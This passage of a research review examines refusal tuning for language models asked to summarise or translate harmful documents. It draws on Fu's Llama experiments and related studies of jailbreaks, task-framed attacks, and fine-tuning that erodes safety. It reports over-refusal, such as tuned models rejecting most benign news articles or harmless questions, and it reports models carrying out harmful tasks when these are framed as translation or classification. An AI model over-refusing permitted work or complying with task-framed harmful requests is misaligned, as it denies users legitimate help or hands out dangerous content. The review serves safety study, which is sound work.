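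This is still an inference from two studies that used different texts and measures. Testing old and new models on the same documents, and reporting both refusals and harmful outputs, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### Newer models and missing benign documents

A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had a higher harmful response rate (0.355) than an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (0.217). Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect. They found smaller changes between successive versions of the older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 0.448 to 0.402 and then rose to 0.435.

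The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo looks less simple when broken down by category. These are the average numbers of harmful responses per document, out of nine, for five of the ten categories:

| Category | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.6 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Graphic violence | 3.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
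| Hate | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

GPT-5.2 gave more harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo in seven of the ten categories and fewer in the other three. The largest increase was for violence, which OpenAI's classifier defines as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. That definition would cover much war reporting. At least part of the increase may be deliberate, given OpenAI's rules on user-supplied text.

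The increase for self-harm instructions is more worrying, because summarizing or translating them could give someone a method. Gemini-3-Pro did much better on these requests, giving harmful responses to very few of them, though it did so for most requests involving graphic violence. This suggests that a model can be permissive about violent descriptions and still strict about dangerous methods. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro were the newest models from their developers in this study, so the study's rates don't describe any models those companies have released since.

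Neither study tested the models on harmless documents, so the results don't show how well any of these models separates harmful documents from benign ones. The least toxic documents in the 2023 study come closest to being harmless, but they are still answers to requests that the models would normally refuse. Llama 3's low rate could mean that it recognizes harmful text well, or that it refuses anything violent or sexual, including crime novels and medical leaflets.

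A comparison by Chu and colleagues weakly suggests that users like more cautious models less. It set the harmful response rates of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo against their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between model answers. The more often a version responded harmfully, the higher it ranked. Three versions of one model are far too few to establish a trade-off, and users' preferences may have had nothing to do with refusals.

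## The experiment that trained Llama models to refuse malicious documents

In 2023, Fu's group found that Llama 2 would often summarize harmful documents. To try to fix this, they used refusal tuning to train two of Meta's seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, to refuse such documents, then checked whether the models would still work on benign ones. They presented the results in June 2024 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing.

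Llama 2 learned to refuse many of the harmful documents and still summarized about 97% of news articles. But when the researchers trained it on one task and tested it on others, even the best version processed 38% of the harmful documents. Llama 1 refused most of the news articles too when given enough refusal examples.

### Building the training data

The 2,000 harmful training documents came partly from the group's 2023 attack collection and partly from the harmful answers in BeaverTails.

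Each document needed a refusal as its target answer. Bianchi and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the safe answers in their training data, then checked them by hand. Fu and colleagues automated both steps. They ran Llama 2 with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), sampled its answers to the documents, and kept those that matched a list of refusal phrases. They did this instead of using one fixed refusal because they wanted the refusals to vary and to fit each document.

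If Llama 2 never refused a document, there was no refusal to pair with it, so the document was presumably left out of the training set. The set would then lean towards documents that Llama 2 already recognized as harmful, and any model trained on it would tend to miss the same kinds of harmful documents that Llama 2 missed.

The affirmative examples were 20,000 items from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers. The researchers added 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 refusal examples to these and trained a separate model on each mixture. They used five of the tasks from their earlier study: summarizing, translating into Chinese, labelling sentiment, restoring capital letters and predicting the next sentence. They worded the instructions differently in training and testing, so a model could not do well just by memorizing one phrase.

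They tested the models on three sets of 100 documents:

| Test set | Source | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | The topic-varied part of the 2023 attack collection | Refuse |
| Safe answers | BeaverTails answers labelled harmless | Carry out the task |
| News articles | CNN and Daily Mail stories | Carry out the task |

The safe answers resemble the harmful documents more closely than the news articles do. BeaverTails consists of a model's replies to questions that mostly came from attempts to provoke harmful output, so even a harmless reply may discuss a sensitive subject. The news articles are similar to what people ordinarily ask a chatbot to summarize.

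The harmful test set has two weaknesses. The attack collection was built from only 520 requests, and Fu and colleagues took both training and test documents from it. They don't describe any step to prevent answers to the same request from appearing in both sets. A model could therefore have been trained on one guide to tax fraud and tested on another, which is easier than recognizing an unfamiliar kind of harm.

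Some documents in the collection are also quite mild. One that Fu and colleagues reproduced in 2023 lists ways to manipulate people, such as appealing to authority, creating a sense of scarcity and returning favours, and ends by advising readers to use them ethically. Much of it could come from a marketing textbook. If the test set contains many texts like this, a model that refused all 100 would be too cautious.

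### The training objectives

Fu and colleagues wrote one objective for training on a single task and another for training on several. With the sign corrected, as explained below, the single-task objective is

L = −Σᵢ₌₁ᴹ log p(*y*ᵢ⁺ | *x*ᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ log p(*y*ᵢ⁻ | *a*, *x*ᵢ⁻).

The plus signs mark an ordinary Alpaca request and its helpful answer, and the minus signs mark a harmful document and its refusal. As before, *a* is the task instruction. M is the number of affirmative examples (20,000), and N is the number of refusal examples.

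For mixed training, the refusal examples cover *k* different instructions, with B examples for each:

L = −Σᵢ₌₁ᴹ log p(*y*ᵢ⁺ | *a*, *x*ᵢ⁺) − Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ Σᵢ₌₁ᴮ log p(*y*ᵢ⁻ | *a*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ⁻).

In the experiment *k* was 5, and each task supplied 20% of the refusal examples. A mixed model trained on 500 refusal examples therefore got 100 refusals to summarize, 100 to translate, and so on. The affirmative part now includes an instruction *a*, which presumably means whatever instruction the Alpaca item contained, since the affirmative examples still came from Alpaca.

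The paper prints both formulas as sums of log-probabilities, without the minus signs. Training minimizes the loss, and a log-probability falls as an answer becomes less likely, so minimizing the printed sums would teach a model to avoid every target answer, including refusals. The trained models did learn to refuse, so the error is almost certainly only in the notation.

A small example shows how the loss works. Suppose the target refusal has three tokens, and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each calculated after the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is

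−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02.

This corresponds to a probability of 0.36 for the whole refusal (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). The opening token accounts for about two thirds of the loss because the model gave it the lowest probability. If training raises that probability to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.43 and the probability of the whole refusal rises to 0.65.

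Refusals made up only 2.4% of the training mixture when there were 500 of them (out of 20,500 examples), and 9.1% when there were 2,000. Training updated the model's parameters after every batch of 128 examples, so a typical batch held about three refusals at the 500 setting. At the lowest setting, with ten refusals in total, most batches held none.

The researchers trained the model on the data three times. They applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. In a Llama model of this size, which has 32 layers, this means training about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% of the total.

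### Results on the trained task

The simplest test used the same task in training and testing. For example, a model trained to refuse to summarize harmful documents was asked to summarize new ones. Fu and colleagues found that 500 refusal examples worked best among the five settings, and that adding more either helped little or made the defence worse.

The defence also varied widely by task. Restoring capitals was the hardest task to defend, and the models refused only about 30% of the harmful documents. With 500 refusal examples, Llama 1 still processed 74% of the documents and Llama 2 processed 75%. With 2,000 examples, these rates rose to 90% and 85%.

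These four percentages come from a table captioned as showing rates on benign documents, but the column for restoring capitals almost certainly covers harmful ones. Its values match the refusal rate of about 30% that the researchers report for harmful documents, and their remark that 2,000 examples did worse than 500 on this task. The researchers also call a fall in the column an improvement, which would make no sense for benign documents.

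They don't explain why this task resisted the training. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. Restoring capitals means copying the document almost word for word, so the model may have strongly favored starting its answer with the document's opening words, making a refusal less likely from the first token. The group's 2023 study also converted each document to lower case before asking for the capitals back. If they did so again, the model had to recognize harmful content in text that looked unlike most of what it had read.

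### Transfer to other tasks

A developer can't write refusal examples for every task a user might invent, so it matters whether training on one task also teaches the model to refuse on others. To measure this cross-task transfer, Fu and colleagues trained a model on one task and tested it on the other four. The table gives the average task process rate on harmful documents, in percent. The last column is the unweighted average of the other five and is not in the original.

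| Model and refusal examples | Trained on summaries | Sentiment | Translation | Capitals | Next sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 10 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Llama 1, 100 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Llama 1, 500 | 57.5 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 49.3 | 34.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 1, 1,000 | 46.5 | 69.0 | 32.3 | 46.3 | 33.0 | 45.4 |
| Llama 1, 2,000 | 22.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
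| Llama 2, 10 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 100 | 55.3 | 73.3 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2, 500 | 38.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 | 47.0 | 66.8 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2, 2,000 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 59.0 | 58.6 |

Refusals spread to tasks that had no refusal examples in training. Increasing the number of refusal examples from 10 to 500 cut Llama 2's average rate from 94.4% to 53.8%. Llama 2 also learned faster than Llama 1. After 100 examples, its average rate was 65.3%, compared with 87.1% for Llama 1. Llama 2's transfer stopped improving beyond 500 examples.

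Oddly, training Llama 2 on 500 refusal examples for restoring capitals protected other tasks better than that one. The model processed 75% of harmful documents when asked to restore capitals, but only 59.5% on the four tasks it hadn't been trained on.

Fu and colleagues concluded that both models did best when trained on summaries, and linked this to their earlier finding that summaries were the least defended task. The table supports this conclusion for Llama 2 at 100 or more examples, but for Llama 1 only at 2,000. At 500 examples, the setting they call optimal, training on summaries gave Llama 1 the worst transfer of the five tasks. It processed 57.5% of malicious documents, compared with 34.5% after training on next-sentence prediction.

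The result at 2,000 examples is also weak support for the claim, because by then Llama 1 was refusing far too often. After training on 2,000 refusals to summarize, the same model summarized only 28 of 100 news articles.

The comparison is also biased, because each column leaves out the task the model trained on and so averages over a different set of four tasks. For example, the model trained on summaries isn't tested on them. If summaries are harder to defend than the other tasks, its average will look better even if its training transferred no better.

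The 2023 results give an idea of how large this bias could be. Fu and colleagues had tested Llama 2's chat version, before any refusal tuning on documents, on the larger set from which the harmful test documents come. Averaging its rates on these five tasks in the same way, leaving out one task at a time, gives 16.2% for the summary column and between 18.1% and 21.6% for the rest, so the summary column would have come out best even before training.

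A bias of that size, up to about 5 percentage points, could explain Llama 2's 4-point leads at 100 and 1,000 examples, but it can't easily explain the leads of 16 points at 500 and 12 points at 2,000. Training on summaries therefore probably helped Llama 2 more than training on the other tasks did. Separate rates for every pair of training task and test task would show whether this is right.

Even if summaries are the best task to train on, that doesn't mean developers should always train on the weakest task. Restoring capitals was the weakest task in this experiment after refusal tuning, but for Llama 2 it was one of the two worst tasks to train on at every setting with 100 or more examples.

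### Chance and repeated runs

These figures are imprecise because the test sets are small. With 100 documents, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so testing on another 100 similar documents could easily have moved the result up or down by that much. The cross-task averages come from four tasks performed on the same 100 documents, so their standard error is between 2.5 and 5 points.

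Training also adds randomness, for instance through the order of the examples. When Llama 1 was trained on sentiment labelling, its average on the other tasks rose from 41.8% with 500 refusal examples to 69.0% with 1,000, then fell to 56.8% with 2,000. The choice of test documents can't explain changes that large.

The jump may reflect a real effect, since a model trained on many refusals attached to one instruction might come to associate refusing with that instruction and less with the documents. But then the rate should have kept rising at 2,000 examples. The jump could also be chance. Two models trained on the same data might differ by 10 or 20 points, and Fu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and don't mention repeated runs. The choice of 500 as the best number for Llama 2 rests on gaps of only a few points in the averages, so it is better read as "several hundred".

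### Benign documents

The next table shows the percentage of benign documents that the models summarized, so higher is better. "One task" means that all the refusal examples were for summaries, and "five tasks" means mixed training.

| Model and refusal examples | Safe answers, one task | Safe answers, five tasks | News, one task | News, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 10 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
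| Llama 1, 100 | 94 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama 1, 500 | 92 | 83 | 82 | 29 |
| Llama 1, 1,000 | 79 | 33 | 22 | 9 |
| Llama 1, 2,000 | 62 | 54 | 28 | 9 |
| Llama 2, 10 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama 2, 100 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama 2, 500 | 93 | 87 | 97 | 96 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 97 |
| Llama 2, 2,000 | 96 | 93 | 98 | 97 |

Llama 2 kept working on benign documents at every setting, but Llama 1 did not. When all the refusals were for summaries, Llama 1's rate of working on benign news documents fell from 82% at 500 examples to 22% at 1,000. With mixed training, it was already 29% at 500 examples.

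In the text, Fu and colleagues write that Llama 1, when trained with 500 refusal examples, rejected about 30% of the safe answers and 80% of the news articles. The table implies lower refusal rates, of 8% and 18% for single-task training on summaries and 17% and 71% for mixed training.

The two sets of figures probably differ because those in the text accompany a graph covering models trained on the different tasks, while the table covers only summaries. If so, Llama 1 refused benign documents much more often after training on some of the other tasks, and applying the "30% and 80%" figures to training on summaries would overstate its harm several times over.

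Some of the apparent refusals of harmless documents may be counting errors. With only ten refusal examples, Llama 1 still processed nearly every harmful document, yet it was counted as processing only 95% of harmless ones. A model that hardly ever refuses harmful texts is unlikely to refuse 5% of harmless ones. The group's list of refusal phrases included "Sorry", "I do not" and "As an", which can all appear in an ordinary summary. Llama 2's 93% to 96% after single-task training may therefore be about as high as this counting method allows.

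Phrase matching also doesn't measure the quality of the summaries. Bianchi and colleagues checked their models with question-answering benchmarks and comparisons of answer quality, but Fu's group did neither. A model could keep its 97% on news even if its summaries became noticeably worse.

The results are also imprecise because the sample is small. If a model summarizes 97 of 100 articles, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. One refusal per hundred articles would annoy a newsroom, but eight would probably make it look for another tool.

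### Mixing the five tasks

The clearest gain from mixed training was on restoring capitals, the task that had been hardest to defend. These are the process rates for that task, in percent, on what were almost certainly harmful documents:

| Refusal examples | Llama 1, one task | Llama 1, five tasks | Llama 2, one task | Llama 2, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 72 |
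| 500 | 74 | 20 | 75 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 28 | 81 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 22 | 85 | 58 |

Replacing 400 of Llama 2's 500 refusal examples about capitals with refusals for other tasks made the defence much stronger. The rate fell from 75% for the single-task model to 30% for the mixed model.

A likely reason is that varying the requests makes them less useful for predicting a refusal. If every refusal in the data follows a request for capitals, the model may learn something narrow about that request. With five different requests, the most obvious thing the refusals have in common is the kind of document. *Multitask-Bench*, a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, is consistent with this. It found that existing safety-tuning datasets protected models unevenly across tasks, and that a new dataset covering several tasks reduced successful attacks across a range of them.

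Training reduced Llama 2's performance on benign documents only slightly. At 500 examples, its rate fell from 97% to 96% on news and from 93% to 87% on safe answers. The second drop involves only six documents, so it could be due to chance. Llama 1's rate on news fell much further, from 82% to 29%, so its good score on harmful documents came largely from refusing documents of every kind.

Adding more mixed refusals weakened Llama 2's defence on capitals, with the rate rising from 30% at 500 examples to 52% at 1,000 and 58% at 2,000. Fu and colleagues noticed a similar decline in the cross-task results but don't offer a mechanism. With Llama 1, more examples of refusing mostly produced more refusals, as one would expect.

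They acknowledge that mixed training still let many malicious documents through. They tried only equal shares of the five tasks, and suggest that some may need more refusal examples than others. Restoring capitals would be an obvious candidate for more.

### What the models may have learned instead

The refusal examples differed from the Alpaca examples in length as well as harmful content. Each refusal example contained a document of several hundred tokens, while Alpaca consists mostly of short instructions, some with a short passage attached. A model could therefore reduce its loss by learning to refuse whenever the input is long. This is an inference from the design, and Fu and colleagues didn't test it.

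After training on 1,000 refusals to summarize, Llama 1 still summarized 79% of the safe answers but only 22% of the news articles. If the model had been overreacting to sensitive subjects, it should have summarized a larger share of the news articles than of the safe answers, because the safe answers came from provocative questions. Length is a better explanation, since news articles are usually much longer than BeaverTails answers, although a general reaction to anything that reads like an article would produce the same results.

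Llama 2 summarized 97% of the news articles, which counts against the idea that the models learned to refuse any long input. It had the same training data and could have learned that shortcut, but it evidently relied on something else.

The task instruction was another possible cue for refusal. In the single-task data, requests to summarize a document were almost always paired with refusals, because the affirmative examples were general Alpaca items. A model that had learned only to refuse summaries would also refuse to summarize benign documents and would still translate harmful ones. Llama 2 did neither, but its refusals transferred imperfectly to other tasks, which suggests that the instruction had some influence.

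A third cue, phrasing, is harder to rule out. Documents produced by the same attack are often phrased alike. One text in the collection, on homemade firearms, begins "Sure, here's a tutorial", and the burglary manual ends by inviting questions about its instructions, while news stories do neither. A model that had learned to recognize such compliant chatbot answers would refuse many of the harmful test documents, which came from the same collection, and accept every news article.

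The harmful BeaverTails answers in the training set make this cue less reliable, because they didn't come from the attack. Llama 2's high rate on the safe BeaverTails answers also shows that it didn't react to machine-written text in general. But a manual that a user found online might lack whatever phrasing the model learned to rely on, and none of the three test sets contains harmful text written by people.

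The researchers could have removed two of these shortcuts by adding long harmless documents, with the same five task instructions and proper answers, to the affirmative examples. Neither length nor the instruction would then have predicted a refusal. Adding harmful documents written by people to the test set would have shown whether the models relied on the third shortcut.

### Which Llama 2 the group trained

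Meta released Llama 2 in a base version, which was only pre-trained, and a chat version, which also had safety training. Fu and colleagues call their model "Llama2-7B" without specifying the version. The name doesn't show which version they mean, because they use nearly the same name for the model that wrote the refusals, which must have been the chat version, and they also used it for the chat version in 2023. Llama 1 had no chat version.

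The results don't show whether Llama 2 was a base model or a chat model either. With ten refusal examples, it processed more than 90% of the harmful documents on tasks it hadn't trained on. A base model taught to follow Alpaca's instructions would do that, but a chat model might too, if 20,000 examples of helpful answers had weakened its safety training. Fu and colleagues cited work in which a few hundred fine-tuning examples undid a model's learned refusals, and *Multitask-Bench* found that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks such as translation or writing code weakened safety.

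The answer affects how to interpret the difference between the two Llamas. If the group started with the base version of Llama 2, it probably judged benign documents better because of better pre-training, and a newer base model might do better still. If they started with the chat version, remaining effects of its earlier safety training may have helped. The refusals in the data were also in Llama 2's own style, so it could have been relearning behaviour that was new to Llama 1.

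The experiment lacks an important comparison with the chat version of Llama 2. Without any of this training, the chat version had processed an average of 16% of harmful documents across the four tasks other than summarizing, while the best refusal-tuned Llama 2 processed 38%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from 1,000 documents and the second from 100 of them, and the instructions may have been worded differently. But the gap is large, and it suggests that downloading the chat version would have given better protection against harmful documents than this training did.

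The 2023 study included no benign documents, so it is unknown whether the chat version would also have summarized 97% of the news articles. Running the unchanged chat version on the three test sets would have shown this, but would have required a few hundred more responses per task.

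## Other training experiments on refusal data and benign data

Fu's group adapted its mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions from an earlier experiment on short requests. Other researchers have since varied the refusals, the benign examples or the order of training. Few of them gave their models documents to work on, but they made several comparisons that Fu's group did not.

### The original recipe

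The earlier experiment, by Bianchi and colleagues, started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the questions as instructions. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They added up to 2,000 of these instructions, with safe answers, to ordinary Alpaca instructions. They trained three models, Falcon-7B and two sizes of Llama 1, and saw similar patterns in all of them.

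Without safety examples, the smaller Llama gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered its harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Those larger amounts were about 2% to 5% of the mixture, a range that includes the paper's headline figure of 3%. The model that produced the scores also rated answers to some harmless requests as harmful, but OpenAI's moderation classifier showed the same improvement.

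The training left standard test scores almost unchanged. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smaller Llama scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests moved by at most about 0.3 points. These tests can't detect over-refusal, because they compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers and the model can't refuse.

Over-refusal increased. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", even though ordinary instructions still made up 91% of its training data. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because the data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

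### Changing the form of the request

The same team also trained models on the original questions instead of the instructions made from them. These models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions, even though both sets covered the same subjects. An even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. So training a model to refuse "How do I break into a house?" only partly taught it to refuse "Write a guide to breaking into a house", and "Translate this guide" is even further from the training data.

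Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested these larger changes of task in *Multitask Mayhem*, the first version of *Multitask-Bench*. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time: summarizing scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English, or labelling the sentiment of stock-market news. They then gave each model 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing text, writing code, translation and classification. Most of the harmful translation prompts seem to be single sentences from two collections of hateful or stereotyped statements, so they combine an ordinary task with a very short harmful text.

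Before and after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 4% of direct requests for harmful text. The other prompts produced very different results. These are the percentages answered, according to a GPT-4o judge that agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% to 97% of responses:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful code | Harmful translation | Harmful classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
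| GPT-4o-mini | None | 12.0 | 91.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 14.0 | 93.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 48.0 | 95.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Translation | 6.0 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 8.0 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Summaries | 8.0 | 6.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code | 16.0 | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Translation | 0.0 | 8.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | None | 39.2 | 29.4 | 80.4 |
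| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Summaries | 33.3 | 43.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Code | 90.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Translation | 25.5 | 98.0 | 91.0 |

Fine-tuning Llama on harmless code increased how often it answered harmful translation prompts from 29.4% to 100%, but increased how often it answered direct requests for harmful text only from 0% to 4%. A test that used only direct requests would have missed nearly all of this damage.

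According to the study's abstract, models answered 73% to 92% of harmful translation and classification prompts. Two results are below that range: Gemini's highest rate on either task was 55.4%, after fine-tuning on sentiment labels, and the original Llama's rate on translation was 29.4%.

Fine-tuning on scientific summaries did the least damage overall. This is mildly reassuring for a company that wants to adapt a model to summarize reports, but the test set had no harmful texts to summarize, so it didn't measure whether the model became more willing to summarize them.

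Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Each prompt accounts for about two percentage points, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Llama's rise to 98% or 100% on translation is probably too large to be due to chance.

Jan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by adding 200 of Bianchi's safety examples, all requests to write text, for every 1,000 fine-tuning examples. These typically failed to reduce the rates for harmful translation and classification. To fix this, the team built a dataset of 2,020 harmful prompts covering all four kinds of task, which reduced successful attacks across several tasks. According to *Multitask-Bench*, it didn't make the models less helpful overall.

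The new set also used different sources and covered different harms, so the variety of tasks may not explain all of the improvement. The translation examples are especially relevant to documents. The researchers made them by having uncensored models answer harmful prompts and then running the material through Google Translate. Fu's group got its harmful documents in a similar way.

A related experiment also supports matching the safety data to the task. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning on tasks with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. They found that safety examples imitating the format and prompting style of the task data restored safety better than existing methods. For a model that will translate contracts, the equivalent would be examples of refusing harmful texts that are laid out like the contracts and come with the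 same translation instruction.

Such a model would also need tests in more than one language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuning on benign data increased compliance with adversarial requests fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages used for training and testing. The fine-tuning could also make a model refuse too much, and a safety test only in English might miss either error.

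### Benign examples that look harmful

Most of the Alpaca instructions in Bianchi's and Fu's mixtures look nothing like harmful requests, so a model can answer them all correctly and still refuse anything that sounds dangerous. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained on benign examples that look like attacks, and measured both how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones.

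They worked with two Llama 3 chat models and with *jailbreaks*, prompts that use role play, invented scenarios or similar devices to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. The team sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The difficulty of a prompt *p* was then

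h(*p*) = (number of harmful responses to *p*) / 64.

The researchers kept prompts with h(*p*) above 0 and below 1, because the model sometimes failed on them but also produced at least one safe response to use as the target answer. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one version on the hardest half and another on a random half.

Two further versions received the same harmful prompts, alternating one-to-one with benign lookalikes. A lookalike has the elaborate framing of a jailbreak but asks for something harmless, and its target is a response in which the model had helped. The table gives results for the larger model, in percent except for the last column, which is not in the original:

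| Training data | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of benign lookalikes | Refusals of plain benign prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 1.96 |
| Hardest prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.05 |
| Random prompts | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 1.07 |
| Hardest prompts and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 1.66 |
| Random prompts and lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 1.94 |

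Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse about four in five benign lookalikes. Adding lookalikes to the training data removed 35 of the 61 percentage points of extra refusals in the hardest-prompt version and 49 of the 56 in the random-prompt version. On a second set of lookalikes, training on harmful prompts alone raised the refusal rate from 20.2% to between 74% and 80%, and the mixed data lowered it to 51.2% and 39.8%. The smaller model recovered less and still refused 52% to 72% of lookalikes after training on the mixed data.

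The last column is a measure of discriminability from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of benign lookalikes not refused) − z(share of jailbreaks answered harmfully),

where z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A model that only becomes more cautious moves both shares down together, and d′ stays about the same. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better. The measure is approximate here, since an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful.

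None of the trained versions separated harmful prompts from lookalikes better than the original model did. The version trained on random prompts and lookalikes did about as well as the original, with a few percentage points fewer harmful answers but somewhat more refusals. Fine-tuning on any data may be partly responsible, because a control version trained only on plain benign prompts had a d′ of 1.61. The version trained on random prompts and lookalikes looks better when compared with that control.

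The gain in safety also depended on the test. On WildGuardMix, another collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 3.2% for the original larger model and 2.9% and 4.4% for its mixed versions. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' statement that attack success in the mixed versions stayed well below the original model's on all three safety tests.

The researchers argue that lookalikes work better than plain benign prompts because they show the model what it is getting wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers never mixed plain benign prompts with the harmful ones, so their experiment doesn't test the claim directly. In Bianchi's experiment, 20,000 ordinary instructions didn't prevent over-refusal, which gives the claim some support.

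### Stopping partway through an answer

A refusal nearly always comes at the start of an answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted refusals by two Llama 3 chat models across 800 attack prompts. The smaller model refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice later. Once such a model starts to comply, it will probably continue.

The researchers attribute this to safety data in which every target answer opens with an apology. Their method, *decoupled refusal training*, teaches the model to refuse at any point. Each training item has a harmful request *x*, a refusal *y* and a harmful answer *h*. The loss for one item is

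L = −log p(*y* | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₜ₋₁).

For the first term, the method picks a random length *k*, places the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and trains the model to refuse from there. The second term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position *t* in the harmful answer, so a 300-token answer provides 300 training targets. The harmful tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to write them.

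Yuan's group trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a mix of 3,000 such items and 60,000 ordinary instructions. Across six kinds of attack, the model gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% when trained with standard safety examples. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed.

The second term accounted for most of the improvement. One attack hides a request in a program that the model must complete, so the harm only becomes clear as the model writes. This attack succeeded 86% of the time against a model with standard training and 88% with only the first term added. It succeeded 28% of the time with only the second term and 21.5% with both.

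In a document task, the model receives the whole text before it writes anything, including any harmful content on the last page. Stopping late could still help with tasks whose output follows the order of the document. For example, if page 35 of a forty-page file explains how to make a poison, a model that can refuse only in its first few words has to reject the whole file or translate all of it, while one that can stop later could translate the first 34 pages. The same ability might help with restoring capitals, if training worked less well on that task because Fu's models began by copying the text.

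More chances to stop also mean more chances to stop wrongly. Suppose a model has a small probability *e* of a false refusal at each token of a harmless answer. If the tokens were independent, the probability of at least one false refusal in *n* tokens would be

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in ten thousand per token, the chance of at least one false stop is about 5% for a 500-token summary and 63% for a 10,000-token translation. Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a rate of false stops too low to notice in short answers could ruin long ones.

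Decoupled training caused serious over-refusal even on short questions, raising the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest items to the training data lowered that rate to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 60,000 ordinary instructions already in the mixture had not prevented the problem, which again suggests that a few hundred harmless requests that resemble harmful ones do more to prevent over-refusal than thousands of unrelated requests. The improvement may be overstated because the remaining test questions came from the same collection as the 200 added items.

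### Refusals after further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, for instance to adapt it to a company's documents. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, studied how well models keep refusing harmful requests after this further training. They suspected that the wording of the refusals matters. One Llama 3 chat model began half of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". A fixed phrase like this is easy to learn but has little connection to the request, so they expected later training to overwrite it easily.

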